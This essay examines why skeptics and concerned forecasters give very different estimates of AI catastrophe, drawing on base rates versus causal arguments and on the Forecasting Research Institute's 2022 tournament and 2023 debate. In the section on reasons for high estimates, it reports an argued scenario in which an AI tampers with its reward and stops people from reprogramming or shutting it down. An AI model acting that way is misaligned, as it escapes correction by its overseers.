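# Base Rates and Causal Arguments in Estimates of AI Catastrophe

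## Base rates, causal arguments and the gap in AI risk estimates

Forecasters and researchers who estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) arrive at very different numbers. Those who start from how often similar things have happened tend to give low probabilities, while those who reason from how advanced AI would work and what it would then do tend to give higher ones.

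The Forecasting Research Institute measured this gap in a study that ran in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven "skeptics" with low estimates of the risk and eleven "concerned" participants with high ones, and had them debate each other for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports their final estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median was 0.12% among skeptics and 20% among concerned participants, more than 160 times as high. No skeptic ended above 2%, and no concerned participant ended below 2.4%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, two informed people picked at random would probably have closer estimates.

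"Existential catastrophe" here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. A collapse counts only if world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A war or plague that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt.

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, so it does not cover forecasts as far out as 2100. The concerned participants were domain experts whom the organisers picked for their knowledge of AI and its risks.

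The groups also started from different observations. The skeptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics tended to doubt as a guide to the future. Both groups drew on past cases, however, so they differed in how much weight they gave to each kind of evidence.

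### The outside view and the inside view

The vocabulary for these ways of reasoning comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US defence research agency published as an article in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information is about the particular case, and distributional information, or base-rate data, is about the outcomes of similar cases. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional information.

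A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind, and those cases are the reference class. If 40 of 100 comparable projects failed, the base rate of failure is 40% and the 100 projects are the reference class.

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished an "external" from an "internal" approach to prediction. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) called these the outside view and the inside view, the names still used today. The outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and looks at the statistics of a class of similar cases. The inside view builds the forecast from the details of the case, using plans and scenarios of how it will unfold. A causal argument about AI catastrophe is an inside-view argument because it describes the steps by which AI would cause the catastrophe.

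Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely far too heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Their main example was the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of earlier projects running late. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that the error often persists where people are penalized for underestimating. Planners also underestimate because they ignore mishaps that are each unlikely, such as late deliveries, strikes and unusual weather, any of which can delay a building. The chance that at least one occurs may still be large. With ten independent mishaps at 5% each, it is about 40%. An outside view accounts for mishaps without listing them, because the completion times of earlier buildings already include their effects.

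Kahneman and Tversky had another reason to distrust judgments that rest on the details of the case alone. When people state a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to their seeing the same patterns repeatedly and learning the outcome soon after each prediction. Nobody gets this kind of feedback about human extinction, whether they reason from base rates or from the details of the case.

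### The textbook committee

Kahneman's best-known illustration is a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. He describes it in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, an excerpt from one of his books. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked each member to write down privately how long the team would need to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

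He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the team compared in skill and resources, Fox placed it slightly below average. So the shortest time in the reference class was nearly three times the team's most pessimistic guess, and failure, which no member had considered, had a base rate of about 40%. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it. The 1993 account, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces on the web forum LessWrong, has the same figures.

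| Source of the forecast | Time to finish | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own estimates | 1.5 to 2.5 years | Not considered |
| Fox's memory of similar teams | 7 to 10 years | About 40% |
| What happened | 8 years | Finished, but never used |

Fox wrote down an optimistic figure along with everyone else, although he already knew the history of the other teams. He learned nothing new about the project between his two answers, but the second question prompted him to use knowledge he had left out of the first. A person can therefore make two very different forecasts from the same knowledge, depending on which kind of evidence they consult.

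The story is weak evidence that the outside view works, as Kahneman acknowledges when he calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke. The data also came from one man's recollections. Kahneman says the argument for the outside view has to rest on general grounds and depends on a proper choice of reference class. He also treats the base rate as a starting point, which the forecaster should adjust for what is known about the specific case.

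Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to decide how far to adjust. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates its average, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, and then judges how well such intuitions predict outcomes in this field. That last judgment is a correlation, ρ, which here runs from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). The corrected figure is

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average).

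In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a ρ of about 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. An editor whose hunches had no predictive value should forecast 4,000 for every book. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and noted that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

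They also saw limits to this method. They regarded many prediction problems as essentially unique, with little or no relevant record, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. In such cases, they wrote, the expert has only singular information to go on. They also conceded that a method that pulls every estimate toward the average of past cases will almost never predict an outcome beyond anything yet observed. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly expecting many others. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is harder to apply to a question that comes up once, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that would by definition lie outside the historical record.

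Since then the terms have spread beyond this procedure. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complained that people concerned with AI forecasting now apply "outside view" to trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. One model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of things people call outside views and his list of things they call inside views. Some readers defended the wider usage. One argued that the items on the outside list rely on patterns and those on the inside list rely on mechanisms, and that this distinction is worth having even if neither is always better. Kokotajlo's complaint still matters for the AI debate, because a low estimate credited to "the outside view" may not rest on any count of cases.

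### How each style would begin on AI

FRI asked whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A forecaster who takes the outside view looks for a class of comparable events and counts how many ended in catastrophe. If the class is powerful new technologies, none has caused human extinction or a permanent collapse, so the forecaster starts with a very small estimate, then adjusts it up or down based on facts about AI. The starting estimate depends heavily on the class, and would be far higher if the class were species that met a more intelligent competitor.

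A forecaster who takes the inside view asks what would have to happen. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their groups had different expectations on four matters, and these convert easily into the steps of a causal argument:

1. AI comes to exceed human abilities by a wide margin in all relevant domains, well before 2100.
2. Some AI systems develop goals whose pursuit could lead to human extinction.
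3. Society fails to respond adequately to the danger.
4. The AI systems are able to kill everyone, or to cause a collapse that never ends.

The forecaster gives each of the four steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps have occurred, and multiplies them. Someone who gives every step 70% arrives at 24%, while someone who gives every step 20% arrives at 0.16%. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two medians in the FRI study. Both people reasoned in the same way, so different beliefs about AI would be enough to produce the gap.

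The gap could also arise because forecasters weight the evidence differently. Suppose two forecasters agree that the base rate is 0.1% and that the causal argument, taken at face value, implies 25%, and differ only in how far they trust arguments of this type. Kahneman and Tversky designed their formula for quantities such as sales, so its use here is only an illustration. With a weight of 0.8 on the argument, it gives 20%, and with a weight of 0.001, it gives a little over 0.12%. Even a weight of 0.01 would give 0.35%, about three times the skeptics' median. Other ways of combining two probabilities would require other weights, but a skeptic who found the causal argument sound on its own terms would have to discount it almost completely to stay near 0.1%. It seems more likely that most skeptics also think some of the argument's steps are improbable.

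### Style as a correlate of the estimate

Reliance on base rates is a correlate of low AI risk estimates if people who rely on base rates give lower estimates, on average, than people who do not. This could be true even if relying on base rates did not lower anyone's estimate.

The FRI study shows how this might happen. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, and reference class forecasting is one of the techniques the best forecasters use (Conversable Economist, *Reference Class Forecasting*, 2023). The concerned participants were recruited through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and through the effective altruism community, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The two groups therefore differed in occupation, training and social circle as well as reasoning style, and any of the first three could have shaped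 both how a person reasoned and what they estimated.

A person's estimate could also influence their style of reasoning. Someone who finds an AI catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to study detailed accounts of how one would happen, while someone who already worries about it may read many of them. Recruitment could also matter. The organisers looked for concerned participants who could present their side's views clearly, which favours people who reason by explicit argument, and worried people in general may reason this way less.

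An experiment could separate some of these possibilities by randomly assigning forecasters to work through either base rates or causal arguments before giving an estimate, then comparing the two groups' estimates. The FRI study instead asked people whose estimates were already far apart to explain them. Their answers show what reasons they give, but are weak evidence of which reasons produced the estimates.

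*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of optimists and pessimists about AI into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and looks for those on which the two sides disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues allow for a further possibility, that people differ in how much they trust whole categories of evidence. A person's epistemic style is how they habitually weigh such categories, for instance past frequencies against theoretical arguments. If the two camps differ in their beliefs about AI, their estimates should converge once both suppose the same course of events, such as an AI system that can copy itself and resist being switched off. If they differ in epistemic style, much of the gap should remain even then, and a new fact will move each camp only to the extent that the camp trusts that kind of fact.

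## The 2022 tournament: estimates and written reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study followed up on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a larger exercise that the institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The XPT had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other large-scale risks. They estimated the probability of various disasters and wrote down their reasons.

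Rose Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the institute, gives totals of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

### How the tournament worked

Participants made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams, over four stages. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months, and that towards the end each team wrote up its arguments and read what other teams had written. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15.

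Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward, because the answer will come too late for most participants and no prize could be paid after human extinction. The organisers used an ordinary accuracy score for questions that resolve by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts, with higher scores for closer predictions. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

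The questions on each risk covered catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubted that anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but both took decades. Forecasters therefore have no clear historical case to use for a base rate for either outcome. The XPT's definition of extinction is also narrower than the 2023 study's definition of existential catastrophe, which included a permanent collapse with more survivors.

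### The estimates

Hadshar gives these median estimates for AI:

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

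The relative gap is widest for the earliest date, which suggests that the AI experts thought dangerous AI could arrive sooner. But the smallest figures deserve little trust, because in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement of the results, thought tournament participants were less susceptible to this effect but acknowledged that there is very little research on low-probability forecasts.

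Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely each group thought it was that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. For 2100, the estimate is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Ratios of medians are imprecise, but these two are close enough to suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

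The groups also disagreed about other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median estimates for all causes combined by 2100. The experts put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. It reports that the gap in percentage points was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

According to a reader who commented on the announcement, the superforecasters' median estimate for nuclear extinction by 2100 was 0.074%, and the nuclear experts' was 0.55%. The experts' figure is about seven times as high, almost the same multiple as for AI extinction. The gap is small in percentage points because both groups thought nuclear war would almost certainly leave more than 5,000 survivors.

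The clearest comparison on biological risk is for natural pandemics, which have a long historical record. Alexander used that record to estimate about a 20% chance of a large natural plague between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters estimated 4% and the experts 8%, and he considered both reasonable given the progress of medicine. The two groups were even closer on climate warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. He concluded that they agreed wherever clear past data existed and disagreed about things that had never happened. That fits the idea that base rates bring forecasts closer together, although the twofold gap on pandemics indicates that people can interpret the same record differently. The organisers left the catastrophe and extinction questions about pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous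 information, and asked them in a survey afterwards.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Arguments that apply only to AI cannot explain this. Epistemic style could explain it, but so could general pessimism or the way the organisers recruited participants.

A low estimate did not necessarily mean that a participant thought AI risk deserved little attention. When Hadshar and her colleagues asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was in the survey after the tournament, where superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophe.

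### Reasons for low estimates

Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments, and Hadshar collects these with quotations. Most of the debate concerned whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe.

Some arguments for low estimates rested on the record of earlier technologies. Several teams pointed out that AI advances had failed to arrive by their forecast dates before, and one complained of "extreme optimism" in past predictions by AI experts and enthusiasts. McCluskey remembers skeptics citing the internet, which had less effect on economic growth than people had predicted. These participants were using bold claims about new technologies as a reference class and noting that most such claims had been exaggerated.

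Other arguments appealed to humanity's resilience. One team cited people's ingenuity, their "proven ability to adapt to massive changes in conditions" and their spread over the earth. Another argued that an AI would need to control chip supply chains, mining and robot manufacturing before it could attack everyone, and that the world's major military powers would meanwhile try to stop it.

The most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that roughly ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of civilisation. It argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to pursue them. Another team made a similar argument about raccoons, which an AI would not bother to exterminate because they pose no threat to it. One team linked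 the argument to past frequencies, writing that the logistics made extinction very unlikely "based on even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

Other participants expected people to keep control. One team saw no reason to connect AI to nuclear weapons, since nuclear warfare involves delays that make very fast decisions useless. Others expected regulation or progress in AI safety research. A member of one team thought forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they have no base rate for it.

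### Reasons for high estimates

Participants with higher estimates started from the speed of recent progress. One team listed several AI systems, including the language model PaLM and the programming system AlphaCode, and argued that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022. Another team pointed to abilities that nobody had programmed, such as simple arithmetic in the language model GPT-3. Some expected this progress to lead to a feedback loop, in which AI helps improve AI and capabilities rise faster than people can respond.

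One team's AI expert set out a causal argument for why such a system would come into conflict with people:

1. Developers train the system to obtain a reward.
2. In most plausible cases, tampering with the source of the reward costs the system less than earning it as intended.
3. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the system or shut it down.
4. The system would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by preventing people from interfering.

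In other accounts, AI could cause a catastrophe without fighting people. An AI told to prevent metal from corroding might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and one that ran on heat-producing servers might cool the planet. Several AI systems might fight one another for resources, with people as bystanders.

Participants on this side named many possible means in their rationales, including engineered pathogens, nuclear war, control of supply chains and self-replicating nanobots. One team responded to the objection that killing everyone is too hard by arguing that an advanced AI could develop technologies people have not yet imagined. Another wrote that a single careless developer would be enough. These participants saw the catastrophe as disjunctive, meaning any one of many routes would bring it about. The skeptics saw it as conjunctive, since an AI would need ability, motive and opportunity,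 and would then have to defeat every attempt to stop it.

### Did low estimates rest on base rates?

Hadshar lists thirteen main arguments for low estimates. Only two draw mainly on the past: the poor record of AI forecasts, and a claim that attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI as they always have in computer systems. Most of the others, like the arguments for high estimates, concern how AI would work, what it would want and how people would respond. One team supported a higher estimate with past results too, citing an earlier forecasting tournament in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

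The rationales may understate the role of base rates. Each combined a team's views, and the prizes were for arguments that could change minds. A forecaster can say in one sentence that their estimate is low because no such catastrophe has ever happened, while an argument about nanobots or remote tribes takes a paragraph.

There is another reason to doubt that the written arguments explain the estimates. The best-developed argument for a low estimate was that the last few thousand people would be difficult to kill. That would explain why extinction is less likely than catastrophe, but the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe was already nearly six times lower than the AI experts'. Some participants did argue that killing even 10% of humanity would be extremely hard, and that argument must explain much more of the gap.

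Disagreement over the pace of AI progress does not seem to explain the gap either. According to a passage Alexander quotes from the tournament report, the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting progress to slow, and the groups gave similar forecasts of AI's 2030 scores on three benchmarks.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. Under this assumption, the superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100, while the same people had given 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. This was six times the superforecasters' median, down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200,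 the medians were 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts.

Much of the gap remained even though both groups assumed the same event, which is some evidence that they differed in epistemic style. But AGI is only one step in the causal argument, and the groups could still have disagreed about whether such systems would have dangerous goals or the power to act on them. The comparison is also loose, because only 23 AI experts answered and the question about extinction did not specify AI as the cause.

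### Participants' accounts

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most kept their views.

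McCluskey was more worried about AI than most superforecasters. He partly blamed the format, writing that the debate covered too many questions and reached diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, none of whom seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning, though he interacted with only a small fraction of the participants.

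McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He understood how somebody who followed AI through the headlines would see 75 years of exaggeration and expect more of it. His one clear success was with a participant who thought nobody knew how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed the participant to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for causal reasoning, and the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

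McCluskey's forecasts also show how much a single scenario can change the estimate of someone who is open to it. He first put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control at 0.01%, relying on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. After another participant mentioned alien invasion, he began to worry that a nearby alien police force might become nervous about humanity's ability to settle other star systems, and he raised his estimate 200-fold, to 2%. The superforecasters' median for this risk was 0.0043%. Many people will take this as a warning against trusting causal stories, but he may have taken seriously a possibility that others ignored.

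Another participant, Damien Laird, doubted that comment threads, with replies hours or days apart, could change people's minds. He had often changed his own mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in such a thread, and throughout the tournament he wanted to arrange calls to examine people's assumptions. A participant who commented on the announcement remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also remembered never getting to know his dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates. These accounts come from the few people who chose to write about the tournament. If they are representative, the lack of persuasion is only weak evidence that the disagreement is too deep for argument to resolve.

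### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring produced a finding that seems to favour low estimates. Within both groups, the people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar compares the best fifth of each group with the group as a whole:

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-predicting fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Best-predicting fifth (5 people) |
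|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Five experts are too few to support much, but the pattern also held for the other risks, and superforecasters also scored better overall. If people who predict other forecasters well also tend to predict events well, the lower figures deserve more weight. Hadshar cites evidence that the two skills go together on short-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether they do on questions about 2100.

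Superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' estimates. The two groups predicted the experts' estimates about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed many forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's habits.

The scores could also favour low estimates for a reason unrelated to skill. People often assume that others think as they do. Anyone who does this will predict the median worse the further their own estimate is from it, whether or not that estimate is right. Most participants gave low estimates, so this would mostly lower the scores of those who gave high ones. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts, which fits this explanation.

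Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering interpretation. The strong proponents gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Karger and colleagues would expect this pattern from people who look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and who do so more freely when they are less likely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. This is a serious possibility, but a forecaster who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

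### Expertise and epistemic style

The XPT is limited as evidence on base rates and causal arguments mainly because it compared superforecasters with experts and did not measure anyone's epistemic style. Group membership is a poor substitute for that measure. McCluskey, for example, counted as a superforecaster but accepted causal arguments that most other superforecasters rejected. The groups also differed in social circle, as in the 2023 study. 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

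A better test would compare people within each group, to see whether superforecasters who rely heavily on base rates give lower estimates than those who do not. That requires each person's reasons and estimate. The team rationales cannot be used for this because they combine the arguments of people whose estimates differed widely.

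## How skeptical and concerned forecasters reasoned in the 2023 study

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study recorded each participant's estimate alongside their own reasons, whereas the rationales from the 2022 tournament were written by teams. The institute also meant the study to address complaints about the tournament. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the main arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If too little contact with opposing views explained the gap between the two groups' estimates, a longer and better organised debate should have narrowed it.

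### How the debate worked

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited all eleven skeptics from the 2022 tournament. Each had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for well-reasoned written arguments and for working well with others. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Several of these concerned participants had strong public records on short-range forecasting questions.

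For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, so the average participant had moderated calls with only about three of the eleven people in the other group.

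The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Part of the difference came from the study's design. The organisers asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and other material on existential risk from AI. They held three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, which most skeptics attended. The concerned participants had no comparable programme on the skeptics' arguments. The study is therefore a better test of whether long exposure to causal arguments persuades skeptics than of whether long exposure to skeptical arguments persuades concerned participants.

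### How far the estimates moved

These are the estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at the start and end of the project:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Five of the skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. Six of the concerned forecasters lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs.

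Three of those six gave policy and public attention as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were starting to respond to it. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public opinion made governments and companies more likely to slow or stop AI capabilities research. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. A third, after thinking harder about regulation, went from 21% to 18% because they expected at least the European Union and the United States to adopt useful rules.

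Those three reductions total 38 percentage points. The fall in the concerned group's mean implies a total reduction of about 51 points across all eleven people, so roughly three quarters of that reduction came from participants who credited policy. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating, but by the participants' own accounts, the skeptics' arguments explained little of the change.

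Of the other three, one did not explain the change. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which is also a bad outcome, so the change did not mean they were less worried. The third cited a better understanding of the base rate of extinction among other species after humans arose.

This last reason is the most relevant to how people use base rates. The concerned group's main historical example, the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, counts only the species that were lost. A base rate also has to include the species that survived, and this participant presumably found that a smaller proportion had died out than they had assumed. One case cannot show how concerned forecasters generally treat base rates, but this participant did change an estimate in response to a base rate.

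Small changes of view are not unusual when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations, about 34% described some change of belief, about 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies with their opponents and so had new data to respond to. The participants in the AI study mostly had one another's arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that reading comments and talking gave participants little new evidence about what AI will do.

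The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the title that *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, uses to cite it. The new subtitle refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration" instead of the earlier report's "the potential and pitfalls".

The strict definition of existential catastrophe explains only part of the gap. The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics. Dividing each group's final median for existential catastrophe by these figures gives about 63% for the concerned and 12% for the skeptics. These percentages are only a rough guide to how likely each group thought such a disaster was to end in extinction or permanent collapse, partly because a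 collapse need not begin with so many deaths in five years. The same calculation for the 2022 tournament gives much closer figures for the two groups. The 2023 groups therefore seem to have disagreed both about whether AI would kill most people and about whether humanity would recover.

### Whether each side understood the other

After the project, the organisers sent participants a postmortem survey that asked them, among other things, for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under headings, so readers can compare the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for it. In the table, "alignment" means making an AI system's goals match what people want. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding being shut down.

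| Argument | Supports | Skeptics named it | Concerned named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go wrong | Lower risk | Yes | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Lower risk | Yes | Yes |
| Theory without real examples deserves little weight | Lower risk | Yes | Yes |
| People can probably keep AI under control | Lower risk | Yes | Yes |
| AI may have no wish to harm many people | Lower risk | Yes | No |
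| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Lower risk | Yes | No |
| Base rates are hard to use here | Higher risk | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is very fast | Higher risk | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment is a hard problem | Higher risk | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Higher risk | Yes | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Higher risk | Yes | Yes |
| Survival would need many things to go right | Higher risk | No | Yes |
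| Powerful, poorly understood technology is risky | Higher risk | Yes | No |
| Extreme dangers call for caution even if unlikely | Higher risk | Yes | Much less often |

Nine of the fourteen arguments appear in both groups' answers, so the participants had plainly listened to one another. The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case left out the points that an AI might have no wish to harm people and that the century might end before a catastrophe could happen, although a few individual comments came close. The skeptics' summary of the concerned case left out the point that many things would have to go right for people to survive, for which Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant. All three omitted arguments are about what to expect if nothing unusual happens, and the two sides had very different expectations about that.

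The skeptics' liking for the argument from caution is consistent with their low estimates, because a person can think an unlikely disaster deserves serious precautions without thinking it any more likely. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the misunderstanding explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged for themselves how well the answers matched and did not ask participants directly whether the other side had understood them. A participant could also list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied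 or very dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Karger, who co-wrote the study and took a firmer view. He said that readers could reject the misunderstanding explanation, though he invited them to judge the discussions for themselves. He argued that critics can always say participants should have spent longer, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. But nobody in the study worked much more than 100 hours, so it provides no evidence either way about the effect of 1,000.

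### Which claim is extraordinary

Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the groups' disagreement reflects differences in worldview that extend beyond AI. In their clearest example, both groups accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill all of humanity, which has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humanity will go on surviving alongside AI that is smarter than people.

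This framing is the researchers' own, but it fits the participants' answers in the postmortem survey well. The researchers gave skeptics aliases beginning with A to K and concerned participants aliases beginning with P to Z. Gus, a skeptic, named "the challenge to risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence" as one of the skeptics' best arguments. Blake, another skeptic, wrote that the concerned spent too much time "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" and compared their fears to Y2K, the worry that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Gus and Blake saw extinction as the surprising claim, and they thought it needed far more evidence than a story about how it might happen.

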